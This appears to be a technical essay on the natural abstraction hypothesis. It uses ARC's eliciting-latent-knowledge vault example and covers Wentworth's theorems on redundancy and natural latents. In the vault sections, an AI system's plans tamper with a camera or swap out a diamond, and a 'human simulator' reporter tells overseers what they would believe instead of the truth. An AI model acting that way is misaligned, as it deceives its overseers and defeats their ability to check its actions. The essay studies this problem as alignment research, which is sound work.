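# Natural abstractions as a bridge from microphysical simulation to human concepts

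## The question and the terms it needs

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a physical system has compact summaries, such as the temperature of a gas or the position of a chair, which contain almost all the information about the system that matters from a distance. Under this hypothesis, human concepts are summaries of this sort, and very different learning systems come to use the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend), proposed the hypothesis in 2021. Alignment researchers care about it because an AI system could model the world accurately in terms that no human uses, and people would still want to ask it questions in everyday terms.

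The extreme case is a program that simulates matter atom by atom. Suppose it stores the position and momentum of every atom in and around a vault, including the atoms of a security camera and a diamond on a pedestal. Physicists call such a complete low-level description a *microstate*. The program is a *microphysical simulation* because it uses the laws of physics to step the microstate forward and has no variables for diamonds, cameras or thieves. It predicts the video feed from the atoms in the camera, and its predictions are always right. If a thief takes the diamond and props a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens, the program correctly predicts that the feed will still show a diamond.

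A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 carbon atoms, and the program has coordinates that place every one of them in the thief's pocket. These coordinates imply that the diamond is gone, but no variable stands for that fact, and a person who scrolled through the numbers would never notice it.

### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the vault as a test case for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. This version uses a learned model in place of the particle simulation in the story above. An AI system runs a building full of sensors and actuators to keep a diamond safe. Its core is a *predictor*, which takes the camera stream so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. The system searches through many sequences,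 people or a model trained on their judgments evaluate the predicted videos, and the system executes a plan whose video looks good. Many plans are far too complicated for a person to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce just as good a video as a plan that stops the thief.

The predictor correctly forecast the outcome of that complicated plan, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could hardly have done so if nothing inside it registered the tampering. This is *latent knowledge*, which a model's predictions depend on but which doesn't appear in its ordinary outputs. They admit that they have no formal definition of "knowledge" and offer informal criteria instead. The question should concern something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track that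 thing, and the tracking should be part of why the model predicts well. The particle simulation seems to meet these criteria, although calling a pattern across 10^22 sets of coordinates a "feature" stretches the word.

The obvious remedy is a *reporter*, a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. We could train it on cases where a weak AI operates the vault, so that any tampering is crude and easy to see. People would answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and we would train the reporter to match their answers, hoping that it keeps answering truthfully when the plans become more sophisticated.

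To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. Two quite different reporters fit the training data:

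- A *direct translator* answers from what the predictor represents about the world. It loops over the points, finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options that location falls under, and gives that answer.
- A *human simulator* takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video. It then works out what a person who saw all that would believe, and gives that answer.

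The training labels are human judgments about videos, and the designers picked scenes where those judgments are right. On these scenes the truth matches what the human believes, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the error that training reduces). If people sometimes make mistakes in labeling, the human simulator has lower loss because it copies their mistakes. Otherwise, the reporters give different answers only when a plan is good enough to fool a human viewer, which is also the only case where a reporter is needed. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training would produce the human simulator, only that nothing in the data rules it out.

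Better training data solves only part of the problem. If a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the scenes herself, the ordinary human simulator gets some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, one who checks for every trick a human operator could think of, matches her labels again, and it still fails on a trick that no human would understand. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train language models, still uses the original report's contrast between direct translator and human simulator to explain the problem.

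### Mismatched ontologies

The (x, y, z) example is an easier case than it looks. One of the values at a point is apparently "diamond", so the predictor already has the human's concept and only stores it differently. A particle simulation has "carbon atom" at that point, surrounded by others, and someone has to supply the step from carbon atoms to a diamond.

In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of things and variables a model uses to describe the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when a model's variables do not correspond simply to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues call a special case of their problem *ontology identification*. In this case, the learned model does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main challenge is to work out the correspondence. They were very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty this case covers,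 and guessed anywhere from 5% to 50%.

Their standard illustration is a deep change in physics, where humans think in rigid bodies, Newtonian fluids and "complicated stuff we don't quite understand", while an AI models the world as "atoms and the void". They call this a useful mental picture and a good source of simplified examples, but "don't think it's very likely". A footnote adds that if such a mismatch did occur, the translation would probably be relatively easy to pick out, given a suitable penalty on bad reporters during training. They worry most about a messy mismatch, where a model's internal structure reflects reality usefully but is neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts, and may not be something a person would recognise as an abstraction.

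The atom-by-atom simulator is therefore a limiting case, and by ARC's estimate one of the easier ones. We know what its variables mean, so the only question is how to identify a diamond from them. An answer for the simulator would not automatically carry over to a large neural network, because nobody quite knows what the network's variables mean.

### Three claims under one name

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims, which need separate treatment because each has a different kind of evidence.

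Wentworth calls the first claim *abstractability*. For most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. "Far away" can mean distance in space or time, and he leaves room for other senses. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. For a box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls, the summary is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, because chaos scrambles all other information about the balls' positions and motions. Abstractability is a claim about matter, so whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone being there to think about it.

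*Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth's post opens with a strong version, that the summaries are "exactly" the objects and concepts humans typically use, and closes with a weaker one, that "most" high-level human concepts are natural. The strong version would mean that people have invented no unnatural concept and missed no natural summary, and the history of science makes the latter hard to believe. The weaker version allows concepts like justice or good manners to depend on human history and instinct. For the vault, the weaker version is enough, and it has to hold only for a few words with stable meanings, such as "diamond", "room" and "screen".

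The third claim, *convergence*, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures, including human brains and artificial networks, learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as closer to mathematics, a matter of proving which systems will learn which abstractions in which environments. He proposed testing the two empirical claims by running a detailed low-level simulation and checking whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional and matches anything a person would recognise. He proposed testing convergence by training a model in an environment whose abstractions are already known and looking for them inside the model.

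Writers often treat these claims as one. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critic's essay, starts from a one-sentence version of the hypothesis that includes the summaries and the convergence but omits human concepts. This omission matters because all AI systems could converge on one set of summaries while people used another, and then nobody could ask about the diamond.

The particle simulation shows why the three claims need to be kept separate. It is an exception to convergence, since it predicts perfectly without using any summaries. Any hope of identifying a diamond in it has to rest on the other two claims. Under those claims, the summaries are present in the simulated matter, just as they would be in real matter, whether or not the program ever computes them. With a learned predictor of limited size, much depends instead on which summaries it acquired in training. Even perfect agreement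 on predictions would not settle this, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from this point and proves conditions under which one model's hidden variables must be a function of the other's.

### Four meanings of "recoverable"

People who say that the fact about the diamond is "recoverable" from a simulation can mean at least four things. The microstate may determine the fact. The fact may be recorded redundantly, so that one could learn it from any of many separate parts. It may take little computation to work out. Or someone may be able to find the right computation and match it to the human word.

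Take determination first. A *coarse-graining* is a function that maps many microstates to one value of a large-scale variable, and "the diamond is in the vault" is a coarse-graining with two values, yes and no. Some questions need the history as well as the present moment. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person who asks it whether this is the same chair she sat on a minute ago. The answer should be yes, even though no lasting chair appears among the fields, unless someone has quietly swapped in a lookalike, and only the intervening minute can show whether someone did. A full simulation has computed that minute too. So for an accurate full simulation, determination is trivially true, and it is worth very little. If a microstate were a string of N bits, there would be 2^(2^N) different yes-or-no functions of it, and the diamond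 would be one of them. The dispute concerns the other three meanings. (For a predictor that only has to get the video right, even determination can fail, because the model may leave out whatever never affects the feed.)

A fact is redundantly recorded when you can work it out from any one of several parts of the system. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a picture of a bicycle, where almost any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour. Whether the number of atoms in the vault is odd is not redundantly recorded. The microstate determines the answer, and a computer could find it by counting, but anyone who skips a single corner of the room learns nothing about it. Nobody has a use for that concept. According to the hypothesis, this is because no part of the room taken alone gives any information about the answer. Theorems about redundancy are the mathematical core of the case for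 natural abstractions.

A fact can be recorded in many places and still be hard to extract. Suppose somebody pins a photocopy of an encrypted letter to each wall of the vault. If only one message fits, every copy determines that message, but no one can extract it in a reasonable time without the key. Christiano and colleagues also use encrypted text as the extreme case of an inference that takes too much computation for any AI. Large-scale physical facts can be hard to compute too, at least if one has to discover the summary from scratch. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, from September 2021, Wentworth reported that the brute-force way to compute which information survives at a distance requires evaluating high-dimensional integrals over all the noise in between. In general that is a #P-complete problem, a kind of counting problem that he describes as like NP-complete,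 only harder. Even writing down the answer is hard, because an explicit table of the relation between two chunks of a wooden chair would grow exponentially with the number of little patches of wood. But a summary that is hard to find can be easy to use. Once somebody knows to compute the temperature, averaging over the molecules is quick.

Christiano and colleagues designed the vault example to test the matching requirement. "A diamond is in the vault" is one function of the microstate, and "a person watching the feed would believe that a diamond is in the vault" is another. Both might be easy to compute. They agree on every scene that people can check, so a search for the function that fits people's answers could find either. Christiano and colleagues concede that they have no precise account of what the translating functions should do, or even of why such functions should exist in general.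 They do give one reason for optimism, which closely fits the particle simulation. Suppose the aliens who simulate our universe gave us the code, a computer to run it on and the program that renders it as video. Working out those rules unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. Finding ourselves in the running simulation might take only a few years, and the correct correspondence might "click into place" once someone thought of it. But this is a hope about what people would recognise, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how anyone could tell that a proposed correspondence is the right one, for any model they might be given.

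## Why large-scale facts are recorded many times in physical detail

Wentworth's case for redundancy starts with a gear spinning in a gearbox. Every chunk of the metal moves with the gear, so you can find the rotation rate from any chunk by averaging the velocities of its atoms and dividing by its distance from the axle. The atoms also jitter with heat, but once you know the rotation rate, measuring the jitter on one side of the gear doesn't help you predict the jitter on the far side. The motion therefore has a shared part, which you can measure almost anywhere, and a local part, which matters only nearby. Wentworth and Lorell later based their definition of a natural latent on these two properties.

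The chunk has to be big enough. Wentworth imagined patches of about a hundred atoms, which is too few for a single snapshot. An iron atom at room temperature jitters at about 200 metres per second in any given direction, and averaging over a hundred atoms reduces this only to about 20. That is still larger than the rotation speed at the rim of a ten-centimetre gear turning 1,000 times a minute, which is about 5 metres per second. But a cube of iron a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 85 billion atoms, and averaging over them reduces the jitter to under a millimetre per second. If the gear is a centimetre thick, it contains nearly 80 trillion such cubes, and almost any one of them gives the rotation rate to within one per cent.

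A gear is an easy case because it is rigid. Wentworth gave two main arguments for expecting something similar from matter in general.

### What survives a long chain

The first argument is the *Telephone theorem*, named after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line. In the theorem, layers of matter take the place of the children. A toaster warms the air next to it, which warms the air beyond that, and so on to a thermometer across the room. Physical influence moves from neighbour to neighbour, so any information about the toaster that reaches the thermometer has to pass through every layer in between. Statisticians call such a layer a *Markov blanket*. If you know its state completely, learning about one side of it gives you no further information about the other. The layers can also be moments in time, such as successive snapshots of a box of gas.

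Call the layers M1, M2, M3 and so on. The *mutual information* between M1 and Mn is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces your uncertainty about the other. It can't rise as n grows, because all of a layer's information about M1 comes from the layer before. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and for large enough n each step loses almost no information about M1.

Now suppose a step loses exactly nothing. Then layers n and n+1 must support the same conclusions about the start:

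P(M1 | Mn) = P(M1 | Mn+1)

The left side depends only on layer n and the right side only on layer n+1, so some function of one layer equals some function of the next. Wentworth calls this a *deterministic constraint*. Quantities of this kind, which stay the same from layer to layer, carry all the information that gets through a long chain.

A small example shows how harsh this is. Suppose each child passes on two yes-or-no answers, the first always correctly and the second with a 10% chance of flipping it. After one step, the second answer carries 0.53 bits of information about the original. After ten steps it carries 0.008 bits, and by the fiftieth child it matches the original 50.0007% of the time, which is a coin toss. The first answer arrives intact however long the line is. (A child who mishears can ask for a repeat, which seems to bring lost information back. But then the answer had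 survived in the speaker's memory, and a proper layer has to include the speaker.)

A box of gas loses its details much faster. An air molecule collides with another roughly every seventh of a nanosecond, and each collision multiplies a small error in its position by a factor of a few hundred. An error of 10^-30 of a molecule's width therefore grows to a full width in about a dozen collisions, or two nanoseconds. After that, anyone who started with the error can make predictions only from the conserved quantities, such as the total energy and the number of molecules.

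The constraints in real matter are seldom exact, but information can still get through, as an example from Wentworth shows. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, with a small random error in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two pieces to match each of those, and so on. No string exactly matches its parent, but the number of strings doubles each generation, so each generation adds less error to the average length than the one before. Even after endless generations, the average is as good a guide to the original length as one of the first two copies. The cubes of iron in the gear work the same way, since each is a poor copy and there are trillions of them.

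### Redrawing one piece at a time

The Telephone theorem requires someone to choose the layers, and a different choice could give a different summary. Wentworth's second construction, *resampling*, avoids this choice. It starts with a set of variables, such as the states of all the chunks of the gear, and their joint probability distribution. Each step picks a chunk at random, erases its state, and draws a new one from the distribution for that chunk given all the others. Repeating this many times shows what information about the initial state remains in the final one. Any detail that only one chunk carried is lost when that chunk is redrawn. The rotation rate survives because the other chunks still determine it.

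Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, and they usually run it to get samples that don't depend on the starting point. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions* that Wentworth is interested in the cases where that dependence fades slowly or never.

The smallest example is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, you can erase the coin and restore it from the record, then erase the record and restore it from the coin, as many times as you like. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each restoration has a 10% chance of introducing a mistake, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about the original toss remains.

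More copies of a fact preserve it for longer under resampling, but not indefinitely. Suppose N people measure a rod, each with a typical error of σ. We then resample the length given their measurements, resample all the measurements given the new length, and repeat. After T rounds, the length has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). With a million measurements, the drift is 1.4% of σ after a hundred rounds, so the length is practically unchanged. After a hundred million rounds it is 14σ, and the original length is lost. Conserving the length perfectly would require infinitely many measurements, and Wentworth's resampling theorem is about infinitely many variables.

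That theorem was supposed to show that a single summary, consisting of everything resampling preserves, accounts for all the dependence between distant parts of a system, whichever chain of layers connects them. The joint distribution alone would then determine the summary. Wentworth said he was aiming for a physicist's standard of rigour and hoped a mathematician would tidy up the limits. Chan and colleagues wrote out a formal proof of the Telephone theorem but could give only a sketch for the resampling claim. Wentworth also told them that his proof of a companion result was incorrect and that the result itself might be false. That result was meant to show that interactions remain local after resampling, and his original argument for the single summary relied on it.

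Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) removes the infinities. When the sampler runs for T steps, a change can spread by at most one link per step in the network of neighbours, so two regions at least 2T links apart share only what they inherited from the starting state. Given that state, they are exactly independent. But the starting state is as large as the system, so conditioning on it doesn't summarise anything. Wentworth wanted to keep only the part of it that still matters after T steps, and he left open how to approximate that part and how to represent it efficiently.

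Suppose that either of two variables, taken alone, gives nearly all the information the pair has about a third, and that the third is then erased and redrawn using only one of them. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* contained an incorrect proof that the error in this redundancy grows at most ninefold. Alfred Harwood and a colleague found a counterexample, and later one in which the error ratio has no upper limit. The proof scaled down the differences between two distributions in order to use an approximation that holds for small differences, but this scaled down the probabilities at the same rate, so the relative differences never became small.

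After checking, the researchers thought the flaw in the proof was more than 80% likely to be fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They then proved a weaker result. If you force a distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition and then the other, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each one separately.

### How small is the summary?

Repairing all of these proofs would still not establish abstractability, because none shows that the summary is much smaller than the system. Chan and colleagues show that the Telephone theorem does not address the summary's size, since it also holds for a chain that preserves all information.

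Such chains are easy to find. If you know the exact state of a sealed box of classical particles, you can use the laws of motion to compute every earlier and later state. The whole microstate then survives from layer to layer, so the summary is as long as the original. The same is true of the simulated vault, apart from rounding errors. The gas above lost its details only because somebody was unsure of them to begin with. To get a short summary out of the simulator, you first have to add some uncertainty, for instance by asking what would still be true if every atom were slightly displaced from its simulated position.

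In the post on resampling, Wentworth called abstractability "basically proven", while noting that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Chan and colleagues replied that the claim is *about* the dimension. Wentworth conceded the point and said he had been a bit overexcited. He explained that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied a low dimension, which is arguably not true in general.

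Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then worked on AI alignment theory, reviewed the same work separately and was more sympathetic to its goal than to its mathematics. He explained the goal with a box of gas. Without a perfect simulation of the entire box, someone who wants to predict the velocity of particle 57 a long time from now can do no better than a bell-shaped distribution fixed by the average energy. Soares described the gap between that forecast and a perfect simulation as a "vast barren plateau" on which even a superintelligence has to rely on energy. He wanted to know how far this extends to things like trees and windows.

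He mainly complained that he could not get a version of the resampling theorem that worked for finitely many variables. He built an example where the information left in the infinite case differs from the limit of the finite cases. Since the world has only finitely many windows, he couldn't see how the theorem applied to them.

Soares also questioned Wentworth's use of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics. The theorem applies when you are estimating an unknown quantity and a summary of fixed size captures everything your data reveal about it, however much data you collect. The data must then follow one of a family of mathematically convenient distributions, which includes the bell curve. Wentworth had generalised the theorem and hoped to use it to show that natural abstractions always have this convenient form. But the theorem assumes that a small summary of the evidence exists,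 and Soares wanted to know why one should. A small fact doesn't guarantee a small summary. Whether the diamond is on its pedestal is a single bit, but it could take a very long description to capture how a patch of wall bears on that bit through faint reflections and shadows. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he kept confusing the size of a fact with the size of a summary of the evidence about it.

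Considering only infinite distance also leaves out most of the things people talk about. Chan and colleagues note that the gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, where noise has washed it out. It will matter to nobody at the end of the universe. Similarly, the diamond's location is useful across a room or a city, over hours or years, but a theorem about what survives forever would discard it along with the jitter of the atoms.

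Even if little information survives, these theorems don't determine how to divide it into separate concepts. The gear's rotation rate and its temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two. The theorems therefore don't favour rotation rate and temperature over two mixtures of them, although only the first pair would mean anything to an engineer. Wentworth has said that there is a separate explanation for how to divide the information.

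The theorems explain only why information that travels far tends to be found in many places. How much such information exists depends on what the world is like, so researchers have to measure it, for example in simulated matter.

### Copies carried by light

Physicists arrived at a similar idea while trying to explain why everyday objects appear to be in definite places when quantum mechanics allows them to be in a blend of several places at once. Part of the standard answer is that air and light keep bouncing off an object and carrying away information about its position. Wojciech Zurek's theory of *quantum Darwinism* adds that the surroundings end up with many copies of this information. So several observers can each catch a small share of the scattered light, work out where the object is without disturbing it, and agree with one another.

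Under ordinary office lighting, roughly a hundred trillion photons (particles of light) strike a one-carat diamond every second. If a camera needed a million of them to locate the stone, there would be enough for a hundred million separate cameras each second. This is an upper limit, since the stone absorbs some of the light and some of it leaves in directions that reveal little. In a closed room, the walls absorb nearly all the light within a microsecond and turn it into heat, so the record of the stone's location persists only because the lamp keeps supplying new light.

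Quantum Darwinism applies to variables that an object's interactions copy into its surroundings. Light scatters differently depending on an object's position and shape, so these get copied, but the momentum of each carbon atom in a diamond does not. The physics of the interaction determines which variables are copied, regardless of what anyone is interested in, and this is what makes the parallel most useful for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Laboratory tests support the copying mechanism on a small scale, but they have used far simpler systems, such as the spin of a single electron at a defect in a diamond crystal, with a few nearby carbon nuclei as its surroundings. Nobody has counted the copies of a fact like "there is a diamond in this room".

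In the thief's trick, the screen in front of the lens sends the camera the photons it would have received from a diamond, so every copy along that path is a false record. Light travelling in other directions carries information about the screen's edges, its back and the bare pedestal behind it. The pedestal's emptiness is therefore recorded all over the room, and only the camera is badly placed to detect it. The diamond in the thief's pocket leaves much less evidence, perhaps a slight bulge in the cloth.

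### Who chooses the coarse-graining?

A sceptic can accept that large-scale facts are recorded many times in physical detail and still object that "large-scale fact" is a human category, because somebody has to decide which microstates to group together. The objection is strongest where the hypothesis should be most secure, in the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics, the usual model of how large-scale facts arise from small-scale ones.

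Entropy, for example, depends on how we describe a system. In Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, k is a constant and W is the number of microstates that match the system's large-scale description, so a different description gives a different entropy. When a partition is removed from a box with argon on both sides, the entropy stays the same if both sides hold the same gas. If they hold equal amounts of two different isotopes, it rises by k ln 2 per atom. A chemist whose instruments can't distinguish the isotopes will say that nothing has happened, while a colleague with better instruments will say that the gases have mixed, and both will make correct predictions for the experiments they are able to do.

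The reduction also needs an extra assumption about the past. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so an argument that molecular chaos will leave a cup of coffee lukewarm in an hour equally implies that it was lukewarm an hour ago. To block this second conclusion, physicists assume that the universe began in an extremely orderly state. The summaries of thermodynamics therefore don't follow from the laws of motion alone, though this gives the sceptic little support, because the universe's initial state isn't anybody's choice.

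The natural reply, found in the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that a true prediction about a system stays true however anyone represents it, or if nobody does. Energy is conserved in parts of the universe that no human will ever see, and any agent-like thing there has to cope with that. The reply can be extended to coarse-graining, because we can group microstates however we like but can't choose how well the result predicts. For example, one could number the molecules in a gas and track how many of the prime-numbered ones are moving left. This is a legitimate coarse-graining, but within nanoseconds its present value is useless for forecasting anything, including its own next value. Energy is one of the very few coarse-grainings that do better.

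I think this defeats the claim that coarse-graining is arbitrary, but not the claim that it depends on what you can do.

Spin echoes show that information can seem lost to an observer but still be recoverable with the right equipment. A set of atomic nuclei start out spinning in step, then drift out of step and stop giving a detectable signal. A well-timed radio pulse makes them drift back into step, and the signal returns. A summary is therefore complete only relative to a range of distances, times and possible interventions. This dependence causes little trouble here because people and the systems they build to guard vaults share most of that range.

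A subtler version of the objection is that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. If two particles are within a millimetre of each other on a metre-long track, you can work out the position of either one from the other to within a millimetre, so the location is redundant. If you instead describe the pair by their midpoint and the gap between them, you can't work out the gap from the midpoint, and the redundancy disappears although nothing has moved. Physicists regularly use both descriptions. Chan and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that every existing definition depends on how you divide the system into parts.

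Wentworth answers that physics is local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, into small neighbouring patches of space and time. Variables may not mix patches that are far apart, but how you describe the inside of each patch makes no difference. Jenner doubted that this rule could exclude something as ordinary as a centre of mass. Wentworth's answer seems good enough for the vault, because cameras, eyes and thieves all deal with matter one place at a time, and the particle simulation stores a position for every atom. But a trained neural network's internal variables aren't labelled with places, so you can use locality to identify which facts are redundant in the room, but not to find them in the network.

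## When two different models must share a variable

A fact can be recorded all over a room without appearing as a variable in a given model of the room. The particle simulation has no variable for the diamond, and a trained network might predict the same room using variables nobody has thought of. Wentworth and Lorell work out what two such models must have in common if they make the same predictions.

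The two modellers, Alice and Bob, observe the same things, which come in at least two parts, X1 and X2, such as the left and right halves of the vault. They assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2, but each has a private *latent*, a variable that nobody observes directly and that explains why the parts are related. Alice might use the temperature of the room, while Bob uses a list of every atom's velocity. Alice wants to be sure that, whatever latent Bob uses, hers is a function of it, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

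### Mediation and redundancy

Her guarantee depends on two conditions. A latent M satisfies *mediation* if X1 and X2 are independent once you know M:

P(X1, X2 | M) = P(X1 | M) × P(X2 | M)

M then accounts for all the information the parts share. If you know exactly how a die is loaded, for example, the last hundred rolls don't help you predict the next hundred. The error in this condition is the mutual information between X1 and X2 given M.

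A variable R satisfies *redundancy* if each part alone determines it, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. The error for each part is the conditional entropy, H(R | X1) or H(R | X2), which is the average number of bits still needed to specify R after seeing only that part.

Each condition is easy to satisfy by itself. The full microstate is a mediator, because once you know it, learning about one part adds no information about the other. A constant such as the number 7 is redundant, because you can work it out from any part. A *natural latent* has to satisfy both conditions over the same parts, so it contains all the information they share and nothing else. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk, and distant chunks share no other information.

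### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is redundant over the same parts, then M determines R. This holds even if different people came up with M and R for different reasons.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of M, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M. A quantity that is independent of itself must be constant, so R has a single value for each value of M.

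*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a comment on the paper, gives an alternative proof that uses entropies where Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams. The approximate result for two parts is

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2)

where I(X1; X2 | M) is the mediation error. To see why, suppose you know M and want R. If someone shows you X1, you lack at most H(R | X1) bits. X1 can't have told you much that was new, because given M it says almost nothing about X2, and X2 already fixes R except for H(R | X2) bits. You must therefore have known nearly all of R from M.

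A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. This makes them *isomorphic*, meaning they carry the same information under different labels, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

So if Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, as long as his is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a mediator has this guarantee only if it is natural. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, or he could use X2 for the same reason. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he picks, so X1 and X2 must each determine it alone, which is redundancy.

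The converse rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob, including one who memorises half the room. A real Bob might share many other variables with Alice because he had a similar education or has a similar brain. Wentworth and Lorell expect real systems to favour natural latents. A system with limited memory should tend to keep the smallest mediator, and one that has to cope with faulty inputs should tend to track what is redundant. They offer this as intuition and don't prove it.

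### Two thousand coin flips

In their worked example, a third person, Carol, flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the face that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before starting, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The bias is an exact mediator between the batches, since all the flips are independent once you know it. Let R be the majority face in the first batch. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second batch nearly always has the same majority, so it determines R with an error of only 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. That is 6% of the range, and within it the majority is close to a coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty,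 so the average error is about 0.06 bits.

The mediation error is zero and the redundancy error of 0.058 counts twice, so by the theorem, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority face remain once the bias is known. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that the second 0.058 is unnecessary, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so even the looser bound is only about three times the true value.

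The majority face isn't a natural latent, though. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and you couldn't predict that from "mostly heads" alone. The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent. But Carol can't learn an exact real number from a batch of flips, so she has to round. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, she can determine the rounded bias from either batch with an error of about 0.3 bits, but the batches share about 0.9 bits of information that the rounded bias doesn't capture. Finer rounding reduces the amount missed but increases the error in determining the rounded bias, and no choice of rounding makes both small, however many flips she makes.

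An older version of the theory avoided rounding by allowing a *stochastic* latent, which need not be a fixed function of each part, but that version gave weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. Their proof had a fatal flaw, and the problem is still open.

How Carol divides up the flips also matters. If each flip is a separate part, seeing one flip leaves her with 0.81 of her original one bit of uncertainty about the majority face in a large batch. A weaker form of redundancy requires only that all the flips but one reveal the answer. The bias roughly satisfies it, but the proven error bound then grows with the number of parts, because the small leftover dependence at each of a thousand parts adds up. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the flips. Two parts of 500 or 1,000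 flips each give a much better bound, because there are only two parts and each is large enough to give a good reading.

Grouping weakens the conclusion, because it covers only whole groups. If you divide the vault into halves, you learn that each half records a fact, but not that every camera-sized patch does.

### The particle simulation as Bob

If the particle simulation takes Bob's place, its latent is the full microstate. This is a perfect mediator, so by the theorem, it determines every redundant fact about the room. But the full microstate trivially determines every other fact about the room too, so the theorem adds nothing here.

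The uniqueness result is more helpful to someone looking for the diamond among the microstate's countless functions. At most one function, up to relabelling, is a natural latent between the two halves of the room. They can test a candidate by checking mediation and redundancy, without asking anyone to label a scene. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes searching for a compact variable that shares as much information as possible with each part. This is probably easier to compute than optimising the two conditions directly.

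But the search would return a single bundle of everything the two halves share, including the brightness of the lamp, the temperature and the diamond. "The diamond is on its pedestal" is not a natural latent by itself, since someone who knows only that can still learn about the lamplight in one half of the room by looking at the other half. It is at best a redundant variable, and so a function of the bundle. "The camera's view shows a diamond" could be another function of the same bundle, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

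The main theorem limits what a compressed model can discard. Suppose a network summarises the room in a thousand numbers. Suppose also that those numbers account for all but 0.01 bits of the dependence between the two halves, and that either half alone leaves at most 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. Then the numbers leave at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, and the best guess based on them is wrong at most 2.5% of the time. The network must therefore have kept the information about the diamond, whether or not its designers intended it to.

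This works only if the network predicts the two halves of the room. ARC's predictor forecasts a video feed, so the natural parts are two stretches of video. A real diamond and a perfect picture of one look the same in both stretches, so "what the feed shows" meets the redundancy condition but the real diamond does not.

The theorem also limits only how much information is missing, not how long it takes to compute one latent from the other. If a code always turns the same letter into the same ciphertext, the letter and the ciphertext count as the same natural latent, even though nobody without the key could read the encrypted copies on the vault's walls.

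### Nearly the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell show that small errors in mediation and redundancy weaken their result only slightly. But Alice and Bob still have to agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations, which no two real learners do. A person's model and a particle simulation can't agree even approximately once the simulation has a specific microstate, because the microstate fixes details the person can only guess. The comparison makes sense only over a range of possible rooms, before either model includes information about which room is the actual one.

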